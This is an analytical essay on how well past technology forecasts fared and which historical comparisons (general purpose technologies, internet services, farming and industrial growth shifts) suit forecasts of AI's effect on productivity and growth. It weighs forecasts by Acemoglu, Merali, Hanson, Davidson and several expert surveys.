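Both studies found that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too late as too early, which seems to contradict the many premature forecasts about automation and factories. But Mullins measured error in years from the date an event happened, so forecasts of things that have not happened, such as human hibernation, can't count as "too early". The finding therefore leaves out some of the worst cases of optimism.

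The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy commissioned Mullins's study to learn how far it could trust long-range forecasts. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concluded that the organisation had learned little from old forecasts. Many were too vague, such as a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and usually nobody had planned to check their answers, so they had little reason to be careful. Mullins reported that every method beat an uninformed guess, but Muehlhauser did not find the study's version of such a guess convincing.

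### Two verdicts on futurists

Two writers reached opposite conclusions about well-known futurists in 2022. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, relied on a commissioned review, in which reviewers collected predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein and scored them as right, wrong or unclear. He thought Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's poor, and saw no good reason to dismiss long-range forecasting.

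Dan Luu, a software engineer, started with Wikipedia's list of futurists, kept people whose predictions were old enough to check, and graded the predictions himself. He rated the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% accurate and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. He blamed habits such as assuming that exponential progress must continue, rounding facts up, and believing that one technology will solve nearly everything.

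The two samples overlap little, so both writers could be right about the people they examined. Differences in grading probably matter at least as much. Kurzweil reviewed his own predictions and counted 78% as entirely correct. Even if the two reviews covered somewhat different predictions, a gap between 7% and 78% must come largely from how strictly each judge read them. Luu's approach suits economic forecasting better, because a prediction that requires a generous reading is little use for planning. But his percentages are one person's judgements, so I would not treat them as precise.

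### Nuclear power and the revolutions people forget

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that Americans' children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". In the early 1970s the commission expected about 1,000 American reactors by 2000, but the country had only 104 by then. They supplied about a fifth of its electricity, and utilities still charged customers for the amount they used.

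Nuclear power had government money and many able scientists behind it, and in 1954 it looked at least as promising as the computer. Kahn and Wiener still expected people to use nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, another of the four predictions that Albright's panel graded worst. Yet nuclear power seldom appears beside steam, electricity and computers in comparisons with AI, because economists usually choose technologies that succeeded.

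This selection can badly distort a forecast. Suppose experts call 20 technologies revolutionary and four of them transform the economy. If histories later discuss only those four and one famous failure, a reader will see a success rate of 80%, when the true rate was 20%. The average peak contribution would be too high for the same reason. The range of 0.4 to 1.5 points describes technologies that became important, so it applies to a new technology only if it also becomes important.

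Muehlhauser notes that people who believe in long-range forecasting list old predictions that look prescient, while people who doubt it list embarrassing ones. Famous forecasts are therefore poor evidence of how accurate forecasters are in general.

### Which errors recur

Forecasts of economy-wide gains are usually too early. Typical examples are Simon's prediction that machines would be able to do any human job within twenty years and the consultants' ten-year forecast for German factories. Forecasts for particular devices don't show this bias. Intel's billion-transistor chip, for example, arrived five years earlier than *Wired* had forecast.

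Forecasters often misjudge the size of gains by extending a fast-growing trend to everything else. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts how the historian Henry Adams started from the rate at which coal production doubled and predicted in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. *Wired* made a milder version of this mistake in its forecast of world growth. Other forecasts were too low, including Crocker's estimate for electric factories and official forecasts of American growth in 1997.

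Predictions of mass unemployment have a poor record, even where machines replaced a great deal of labour. Predictions that particular trades would disappear have done much better. According to Crafts's slides, the labour needed to spin a given amount of cotton with the best machines fell from 2,000 hours in 1780 to 135 in 1825. Employment in British cotton textiles nonetheless rose from 34,000 in 1761 to 427,000 in 1831, because cloth became cheaper and many more people at home and abroad bought it. Between 1830 and 1860, however, employment grew only 0.1% a year while output grew 5%. Handloom weavers also suffered badly while the industry as a whole was hiring.

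Forecasters have also looked for gains in the wrong place. They looked for them in mines before railways, in coal bills before factory layout, and in internet companies before large shops. John Maynard Keynes made a similar mistake about leisure. In 1930 he predicted a 15-hour working week by 2030. By 2000, full-time British workers still averaged 42 hours in a working week, or 32 if holidays are spread across the year. But in 2001 a 20-year-old could expect nearly 16 years of retirement, compared with fewer than five in 1931. Crafts calculates that expected lifetime leisure rose 46% over those seventy years, close to the 50% increase that Keynes's forecast implied. Much of the added leisure came in retirement rather than through shorter working days.

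Pessimists have often been wrong too, so general over-optimism is not one of the recurring errors. Western Union declined to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent for $100,000, according to the economist Nathan Rosenberg in *Lack of imagination can stifle progress*. Krugman and Gordon both underestimated productivity growth in the years after they wrote. Careful statistical work would not have prevented their mistake. Crafts points out that a modern method for estimating trend TFP growth, applied in 1992, would have given a gloomy forecast just before the best decade since the 1960s.

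## Which past changes to compare transformative AI with

Steam, electricity and computers are a good guide to AI only if AI resembles them in the ways that made their gains slow. Many people who expect transformative AI say it doesn't and compare it with the invention of farming. Others compare it with smartphone apps. Fisher and Severini argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society come more from different views of history than from technical disagreements.

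### Forecasting from a reference class

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman belonged to a team that expected to write a school curriculum in 18 to 30 months. Then one member recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years. In a 1993 paper, he and Dan Lovallo used this story to contrast the inside view, which forecasts from the details of the case at hand, with the outside view, which starts from how similar cases turned out. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* also calls the outside view reference class forecasting.

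Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure for planners. They choose a class of finished projects, check how far each overran its budget, and adjust the new budget to match. Rail projects in his data cost about 45% more than forecast on average, so planners would raise a £1 billion estimate for a new line to £1.45 billion before considering how that line differs from the others.

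Flyvbjerg had dozens of reasonably similar rail projects to work with. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to become able to improve itself very quickly, doubts that the method works without such cases. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), he accepts it for students' homework. Japanese students in one study expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before, as they usually did. Yudkowsky compares each new essay to another ball drawn from a barrel that has already produced many similar ones.

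Yudkowsky complains that people play "reference class tennis" with AI. One blogger dismissed the idea of self-improving AI by grouping it with prophecies of a new world, none of which had come true. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, grouped it with farming and industry and predicted a sudden acceleration of the whole economy. Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design, which suggest that any forecast of continuity will look far too cautious. Each class leads to a different forecast, and the method provides no way to choose between them.

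Hanson replied that he had never meant his comparison to end the discussion, and that what mattered was how well grounded a comparison is. In an earlier mailing-list exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky had said that no past situation was similar enough to AI for an outside view. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, cleverly suggested looking at earlier predictions of supposedly unprecedented events, which would include the "New Economy" forecasts of the 1990s. Looking at those predictions tests forecasters' habit of calling events unprecedented, but provides little information about AI.

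*Multitudinous outside views* points out that choosing similar cases requires an opinion about what makes cases similar. The best a forecaster can do is identify which feature of the old cases produced the result and then check whether AI shares it. For example, electric motors were slow to raise productivity because firms had to rebuild their factories, so the comparison with AI depends on how much firms would have to rebuild to use it.

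### General purpose technologies

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best case for comparing AI with electricity and computers. They expect its economic effects to take decades. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so "normal" does not mean minor. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan calls AI transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution. Their disagreement with people who expect sudden change is mostly about speed.

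"AI as Normal Technology" divides the process by which a technology changes the economy into four steps. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and organisations and laws adjust. Invention can speed up enormously without making the other three steps faster.

Their evidence includes about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as scores for the risk of reoffending. Most of these still relied on decades-old statistical techniques, partly because newer models are harder to check. The medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so some of the cases it caught in testing were ones doctors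 already knew about.

In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) allows for an even longer timeline, saying the AI revolution could take a century. He says that most people have so far received few tangible new goods from it, and that society resists change more now than it did in earlier revolutions.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor infer that AI is continuous with past technologies because its effects arrive gradually. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rightly objects that this doesn't follow, since the effects could be gradual only at first. Hanson's farming comparison also allows for a slow start, so a few slow years can't show which comparison is correct.

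### Software and internet services

People who expect AI to spread within years usually point to ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users about two months after its release. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, gives this as evidence for rapid adoption. It cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as a defender of that view.

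Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) criticizes a popular chart that compares ChatGPT's first two months with the early growth of other services. Some of those services were social networks, which are of little use until other people join, and Netflix charged for a subscription. ChatGPT then apparently took another year to go from 100 million to 200 million users. Growth later sped up, and more than a billion people used AI by late 2026.

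A more serious problem is that US output per hour grew only about 1.5% a year in 2005–19, even though smartphones, search engines and online video reached most Americans within a few years. Someone who puts AI in this class should expect it to spread widely soon but have very little visible effect on the national statistics. Most enthusiasts have a larger economic effect in mind.

Aschenbrenner's argument depends less on the comparison than it appears to, because he expects later, far more capable systems to adapt themselves to each organisation and solve the problems that delay their use, which no app has done.

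### Changes in the growth rate itself

The boldest comparison is with the two times the world economy began to grow much faster. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) divides economic history into periods of roughly steady growth. Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, calls it the main attempt he knows of to ask whether an even faster period could follow. The table shows Hanson's preferred version of the model.

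| Period | World output doubles every | Speedup over the previous period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

In the model, output doubles every 6.3 years once the transition to industry is complete. Around 2000, output was doubling about every 15 years.

If the next period brings another 144-fold speedup, output will double every 6.3 ÷ 144 = 0.044 years, or 2.3 weeks. With a 246-fold speedup, it will double every 1.3 weeks. Even the slower rate would multiply world output by about seven million in a year. Hanson admits this sounds fantastic, but says an accurate forecast of farming or industry would have sounded just as fantastic beforehand.

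He also suggests that such a change could begin in one part of the economy. Some sectors often grow much faster than the rest, but nearly all of them slow down as the size of the whole economy limits their growth. Very rarely, one changes the economy so thoroughly that everything else speeds up to match. He tentatively gives science as an example. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. World output took around a century to double in 1750, but it eventually reached a similar pace.

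AI would have to be one of the rare cases in which rapid progress in one technology speeds up the rest of the economy. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, which is fast enough. But computing power had already been doubling every year or two for decades without having that effect.

The evidence for a repeating pattern is very weak. Output has sped up only twice, and Hanson gets a third ratio by treating the growth of animal brains as an earlier period, although brain size is not output. For the time before 10,000 BC, he substitutes two population estimates for output: about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. Two estimates are too few to distinguish steady growth from long stagnation with a few bursts.

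The forecast also depends heavily on the choice of curve. Hanson fitted a second model, with four periods instead of three, which had an average error of 1.8% against 1.7% for his favourite. It puts the next doubling time anywhere between about three weeks and four years. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, which would be extraordinary but far slower than doubling in two weeks. The four-period model also did better in the only test he reports, in which he fitted both models to data up to 1900. It predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the following century, while his favourite predicted 22-fold. In his data, output grew 37-fold.

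Hanson was even less successful at predicting dates. If each period lasts for a similar number of doublings, his preferred model implies that the next one should have begun in 1976 or 1996, though other ways of counting give dates between 2067 and 2120. Growth has also not sped up since the paper came out, although his model implied that it would keep accelerating. By ordinary statistics, world output took between 19 and 25 years to double after 1997. These figures are not strictly comparable with Hanson's data, which make an allowance for new products that ordinary statistics leave out.

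*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Growth?* (2021), by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, makes a stronger argument because it relies on a mechanism instead of a pattern. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output, a loop that should make growth accelerate. The loop broke in the late 19th century, when richer families began having fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra inventors. If AI can do the inventing, extra output can again add inventors. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also notes that machines able to replace human labour might remove the limit set by slow population growth, though it finds it unclear how much weight to give the ancient acceleration relative to the recent slow growth.

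Michael Kremer proposed in 1993 that growth had risen with the size of the economy since the beginning of farming. Ben Garfinkel examined this claim in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and doubted it, largely because the early population figures are unreliable. Curves of this kind, taken literally, also reach infinity on a particular date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to population and got an infinite number of people on 13 November 2026. Davidson's mechanism could still be right for the future even if the ancient data can't confirm it, but the case for it would then rest on an argument about AI, and history would only illustrate it.

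### Existing networks and devices

Electric power needed wires, power stations and new motors, while most people could try ChatGPT on a phone they already owned. The adoption figures suggest this difference sped up first use.

It is less clear that easy access leads to heavy use. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but their use at work made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Published estimates imply that AI makes people 25% more productive during those hours, which would raise overall output per hour by 0.125% to 0.875%. Workers use AI more now, but the overall gain still depends on the share of hours in which they use it and how much more productive it makes them in those hours.

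Narayanan and Kapoor's guide gives an even starker case. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose them on a given day. The better model was already on their screens. (Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began switching to it automatically, so good product design can remove some of these obstacles quickly.)

Sceptics also reply that AI needs a lot of new physical capital. People can use a chatbot on an old phone, but the computing happens in new data centres, whose construction has already pushed up the price of memory chips. Automating work in warehouses, kitchens and building sites would also require robots. Existing devices have probably sped up the start of adoption by several years, but the reorganisation that follows will still take years.

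### Help with its own adoption

An AI system might do some of the work of its own adoption, such as writing the software that connects it to a company's records, drafting new procedures and training the staff. Davidson argued in 2023 that even partial automation of thinking work would speed up later adoption in this way. If so, adoption lags measured on earlier machines such as the electric motor, which needed people to redesign factories around them, would be too long for AI.

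Transformative AI has no good precedent, so the record can only show which parts of the work AI would have to take over. AI might have done much of AT&T's planning, for example, but not its wiring or its regulators' job. Detroit Edison got its customers to electrify after 1905 by sending its own engineers to do the work. In 2025 OpenAI similarly had "forward deployed engineers" help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere use its models, which suggests that AI could not yet do this by itself.

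The sceptics' best reply is that much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit. Because it isn't written down, an AI system has to learn it on the job, one employer at a time, and privacy rules limit how much it can carry from one employer to the next. Learning also has to be slow where mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because all practice on real roads had to be acceptably safe.

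Liability and regulation are different because they require somebody's consent. AI could write a hospital's entire application to use a new diagnostic tool, but a doctor or the hospital would still be liable for a wrong diagnosis. According to a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, about 12% of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

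Defenders of rapid adoption answer that today's figures are not evidence about far more capable systems. Sarma and colleagues accept that this makes the dispute hard to settle gradually. It also means that no evidence available now can count against the claim, much as the computer optimists of 1987 could answer any doubt with "wait." A testable version is that the same kind of project, such as moving an insurer's claims onto a new system, should take noticeably less time with each generation of AI. If it did, that would be evidence that the old lags no longer apply.

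### Faster research

Earlier technologies sped up research too. Scientists had computers from the 1950s, which eventually cut some calculations from months to seconds, but US total factor productivity growth fell sharply after 1973. People still had to choose the questions, run the experiments and interpret the results, so faster calculation sped up only one part of the work. AI would be different if it could do those other tasks as well.

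AI has progressed very quickly in mathematical research. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts gave AI only a 30% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. Yet the Federal Reserve economists who found only a small effect on productivity so far already cite AI's work on one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, as a sign that it is speeding up research. Sarma and colleagues add that AI has progressed faster than Ajeya Cotra assumed in her influential 2020 forecast, which put human-level AI at around 2050. Forecasters can therefore underestimate how quickly AI's abilities will improve, even though they have usually expected its economic effects too soon.

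However, computers can't check most research the way they can check a proof. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, which expert reviewers firmly rejected. This is one early result from researchers with a known point of view, and they plan to repeat the experiment with better models.

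Kapoor and colleagues also use medicine to show why faster discovery may not bring faster results. Suppose a new drug takes three years to discover and eight to test on patients. If AI made discovery instant, the total would fall by 27%, from eleven years to eight. AI couldn't shorten it further unless regulators decided to change how trials work, as Kapoor and colleagues want them to.

AI research itself has fewer such obstacles. Nobody needs a regulator's permission to test a new training method, and most experiments run on computers the developer already controls. AI that improves AI (recursive self-improvement) could therefore move quickly inside a few companies while hospitals and factories changed slowly. Shortages of chips and data, or increasingly hard problems, could still hold it back. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that such external limits would remain, but that their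 thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. Narayanan repeated in July 2026 that the framework holds unless something like this breaks the pattern. This is a large exception because the people they disagree with mostly expect self-improvement to happen.

### A substitute for more kinds of work

Past machines replaced particular tasks, and people moved to others. Telephone operators, for example, could become clerks because the switches that replaced them couldn't do clerical work. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* raises the worry that people did more mental work when machines replaced physical labor, and it is unclear what they would turn to once machines replaced mental work as well.

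AI labour can also grow faster than human labour. A country needs about twenty years to raise and educate a new worker, but a company can run another copy of a model as soon as it has the chips. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, say this is why many standard economic models predict extremely fast growth from widespread AI. They acknowledge critics' complaints that their model leaves out robotics and the slow spread of technology through the economy, two of the sceptics' main objections.

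History gives some support to both sides. Most Americans in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940, and so far economists have found only small effects of AI on employment, concentrated among young workers and a few occupations. But those workers could all do something that machines could not. Horses, to which Wassily Leontief compared workers, had no such advantage, and no new kind of work appeared for them.

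Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in the better position. Once a machine does a task, the task becomes cheap, and people get paid for whatever remains. They think a growing share of jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. They also quote the sociologist Karen Levy on truck drivers, who don't only drive but also inspect and repair their vehicles, secure loads, deal with customers and handle paperwork. Automating motorway driving would leave most of these tasks to people. This argument is convincing for AI that does some tasks well and others badly, but it weakens with each task that AI learns, and supervision is itself a cognitive task that AI might learn.

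### Matching the comparison to the claim

"Transformative AI" can refer to several claims, and people often defend one with evidence for another. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The wording of the questions explains some of that 69-year gap, and some presumably comes from the time researchers think employers and customers will need to adopt the machines.

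| Claim | Most useful comparison | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will raise productivity growth over the next decade | General purpose technologies | AI may shorten its own adoption |
| Most workers will use AI within a few years | Software and internet services | Use says little about output |
| AI will do nearly all cognitive work | No close match | Past machines always left people other work |
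| AI will automate research, including AI research | Changes in the growth rate | Only two past speedups |

General purpose technologies such as electricity and computers are the best starting point for predicting AI's effect on productivity in the next decade. Firms using AI face the same obstacles that delayed those technologies, and the apparent exceptions so far are in how people get access to AI and try it for the first time.

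Full automation of cognitive work is harder to compare with past changes. The older cases are still useful for estimating how long firms would take to hand over the work, since the same managers, customers and regulators would have to accept a capable system. They are a poor guide to wages and growth afterwards, because employment held up in those cases by people having other work to do.

If AI automates research, the shifts to farming and industry become relevant comparisons, because they show that the world's growth rate can change by a factor of a hundred or more. But these two cases don't show whether or when such a change will happen again. It would be reasonable to use them to keep an open mind about very fast growth, and to estimate its probability from evidence about AI research itself.

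Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that should make people reconsider longer timelines: AI that completes software projects that take several weeks on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Such signs matter because economic statistics could give very little warning. In Hanson's illustration of a sudden speedup, the annual growth rate rises by only 6% in the first noticeable year, for example from 3% to about 3.2%, and statisticians routinely revise growth figures by more than that. Within six years, the economy in his illustration has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

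## What forecasts of AI-driven growth assume

Few people who publish forecasts of AI's effect on growth say which past change they are comparing AI to. Most use an economic model to estimate the effect from assumptions about how much work AI can do, how soon employers will use it for that work, and how much money it will save them. These assumptions serve the same purpose as a reference class, and modest changes to them can turn a tiny estimated effect into a huge one.

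*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects forecasts for roughly the next ten years. Most economists expect AI to add 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, while most AI insiders expect 3 to 30 points. If growth would otherwise be 2% a year, the economy would be 23% larger after ten years with an extra 0.1 points of annual growth, and 16 times as large with an extra 30.

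The table shows some of the economists' forecasts, from universities, a bank and two international organisations.

| Forecast | Effect on annual growth | What grows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | +0.07 pp | US total factor productivity (TFP) |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | +0.15 pp | US productivity and GDP |
| IMF economists, 2025 | +0.2 pp | European productivity |
| OECD economists, 2024 | +0.25 to 0.6 pp | US TFP |
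| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | +1.5 pp | US labour productivity, once adoption is widespread |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | to about 18% a year | Output, if AI can do all work within 20 years |

Some of these forecasts differ only in what they measure. The OECD's forecast of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of TFP growth is equivalent to 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth, because firms also buy more equipment when they become more productive.

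The forecasts also share some methods and inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The IMF economists used Acemoglu's method and inputs, and the Penn Wharton model uses one of the same key inputs. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements assumed 1.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth, based partly on work by Goldman Sachs.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel are unusual in basing their forecast directly on history. They predict that AI will add 1.3 percentage points to annual growth if it resembles electricity in the 1920s and 0.8 if it resembles the digital boom. Crafts and Woltjer's estimates would reverse that order, with 0.37 points for electricity and 1.5 for information technology, so even a forecast based explicitly on history depends on which historical estimates the forecaster uses.

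### What economists and other experts expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts from 69 economists, 52 people in AI companies and AI policy, 38 forecasters with excellent track records and 401 members of the public, all surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026. These numbers come from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, which has the same title.

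The median respondent in every group expected US GDP to grow 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically predicted 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Respondents therefore seem to expect AI to add about 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points a year, unless they also disagreed with those forecasters about other things.

Karger and colleagues also described a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks and costs no more than they do. Economists gave this a 14% chance on average. Their median forecast for growth in that scenario was only 3.5% a year, and experts as a whole forecast around 4%. Economists' 80% range for 2050 ran from 1% to 7%. They also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing roughly half of the decline.

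In their written explanations, economists cited the long lags before electricity and computers affected growth, shortages of power and chips, and an ageing population. Some added that no developed economy had sustained double-digit growth. The economists were reasoning from earlier general purpose technologies, even though the scenario described machines that could do most human work.

The survey closed before most of the AI progress of 2026, so 14% may now be too low. But a higher probability would not change economists' growth forecasts much. If growth is 3.5% in the rapid scenario and 2.5% overall, it must be about 2.3% in the other scenarios. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50% would then raise expected growth from 2.5% to only 2.9%. (This treats medians as averages, so it is rough.)

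Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Cunningham had argued that people disagree about growth mainly because they expect AI to progress at different speeds.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. For *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) asked 10,980 American adults in August 2026 what AI would be able to do by 2030, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. They put each person's answers into a growth model, and the median result was GDP growth of 5.3% a year in 2030. When Karger and colleagues had asked members of the public for a growth rate directly, the answer was 2.5%. The two surveys had different respondents, and the model leaves out some obstacles to growth that respondents may have had in mind. Even so, many people have probably never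 worked out what their views about AI imply for growth.

### Multiplying tasks by savings

The best-known low forecast comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). His formula is short:

gain in TFP = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

The reasoning is that a 10% saving on something that makes up 5% of all costs saves 0.5% of the total. Acemoglu took an estimate that AI could affect 19.9% of the tasks in the US economy and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years. Together these give 4.6% of all tasks. He put the saving in labour costs on each task at 27%, and labour's share of the cost at 57%, so the total cost of a task falls by 15.4%. The result is:

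0.046 × 0.154 ≈ 0.0071, or 0.71% over ten years

That is about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the early experiments covered tasks that AI finds easy to learn. Allowing for harder tasks, he estimates a total of under 0.53%. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives transcribing audio as an example of an easy task, because anyone can check the result, and diagnosing a cough or hiring the right candidate as examples of hard ones. It suggests that if copywriters' pay falls while nurses' and teachers' pay does not, Acemoglu's distinction is probably right.

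Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, used the same approach and got a gain 28 times as large. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did short professional tasks, some without AI and the rest with one of 13 models. AI raised their earnings per minute, a measure of speed, by 81.3%, and each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by another 8%. Merali projected this trend five years ahead, to the middle of the decade, which gives a productivity gain of 1.813 ÷ 0.92⁵ − 1, or 175.1%. The forecast is then:

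0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 0.199, or 19.9% over ten years

Merali assumed that automating every exposed task would be profitable, because running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wage. If only 23% of those tasks are worth automating within the decade, as Acemoglu assumed, Merali's forecast gain falls from 19.9% (coincidentally also the share of tasks exposed) to 4.6%. The adoption assumption makes Merali's forecast more than four times as large. The rest of the gap between the two forecasts, a factor of six and a half, comes from Merali's larger gain per task.

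Merali also uses a productivity gain, 175%, where the formula requires a cost saving. Someone who does 2.75 times as much work in an hour spends 64% less time on each task, and a saving cannot exceed 100%. Labour on the exposed tasks makes up 11.3% of all costs (19.9% × 57%). Even if AI did all of that work for free, the saving would fall well short of Merali's 19.9%. The gain could be larger if firms shifted towards work that had become cheap, but Merali assumes that the mix of tasks stays fixed.

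| Version of the formula | Tasks worth automating | Gain per task | Ten-year gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu | 23% | 27% saving | 0.7% |
| Merali | 100% | 175% productivity | 19.9% |
| Merali, with Acemoglu's adoption | 23% | 175% productivity | 4.6% |
| Merali, with a true cost saving | 100% | 64% saving | 7.2% |
| Merali, with both changes | 23% | 64% saving | 1.7% |

Acemoglu's inputs have also dated badly. The 19.9% comes from a 2023 assessment of much weaker models. The 23% comes from research on computer vision, where a firm often has to pay for a system built for one purpose, whereas a chatbot subscription is enough for many kinds of office work. If AI can instead affect 40% of tasks, half of those are worth automating and the saving is 64%, the ten-year gain is about 7%, or 0.7 points a year, which is well within the range for past general purpose technologies.

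Both versions also leave out new products and faster research, which could add a lot. But they may overstate the gains in other ways. Merali's tasks took about 26 minutes each, and the GitHub study of programmers found that speeding up one step does not speed up a whole project by the same amount.

### How fast AI would have to spread

Korinek and colleagues separate what AI can do from how much people use it. The increase in output depends largely on the share of tasks AI can affect, the share of that work for which people use it, and the gain where they do. They present their three scenarios as illustrations and assign them no probabilities. The last row of the table converts their usage figures into a logistic rate of adoption, the measure Griliches used for hybrid corn.

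| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work using AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth that year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Rate of adoption needed | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.74 |

By one forecast's estimates, AI could affect 14% of tasks in mid-2026, and people used it for a tenth of that work, or 1.4% of all tasks. In the forecast's extreme scenario, that share reaches 30% by the start of 2030, a 21-fold increase in three and a half years.

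Past adoption was much slower, with rates of 0.15 for electric motors in factories, 0.10 for computers at work and 0.33 for the internet at work in its fastest years. In the modest scenario, AI spreads faster than motors or computers did, and in the extreme one it spreads more than twice as fast as the internet did. The comparison probably makes the faster scenarios look more plausible than they are, because the computer and internet figures count anyone who uses the technology at all, and using it for most suitable work usually takes longer.

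Anthropic's research institute published the scenarios, and Anthropic benefits if people expect AI to matter. But the extreme scenario is not flattering to AI. Total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, so nearly all of the extra output goes to owners of capital, and 17.9% of cognitive workers are unemployed.

### What double-digit growth needs

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, even though they are enthusiastic about AI and think an explosion in its abilities has already begun. They consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline. They recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that implies. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of 4.7% a year, and becoming ten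 times as rich takes 16.6%.

They accept that an ordinary textbook growth model can produce an explosion once machines can replace workers. But they argue that five conditions must all hold for this to happen in practice:

- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes cheaply.
- The extra output finds buyers, and firms invest to produce it.
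- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

The second condition is the least obvious. Suppose half of all spending goes to a sector that AI can automate, where productivity doubles every year, while productivity in the other sector stays the same. Suppose the two sectors' goods are also poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues use for tasks. As prices fall in the automated sector, people spend a smaller share of their money there, and workers move to the other sector.

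| Year | Automated half's share of spending at the start | Growth in total output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 37% |
| 2 | 41% | 30% |
| 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 10 | 4% | 2.5% |

In this example, total output never rises above four times its starting level, however productive AI becomes. If the automated part began as a tenth of spending, output would grow by 6% in the first year and never by more than 23% in total. The outcome depends on how much of the economy AI can automate. If it can automate half, a few years of double-digit growth are quite possible, but they don't last unless AI keeps taking over more of the rest.

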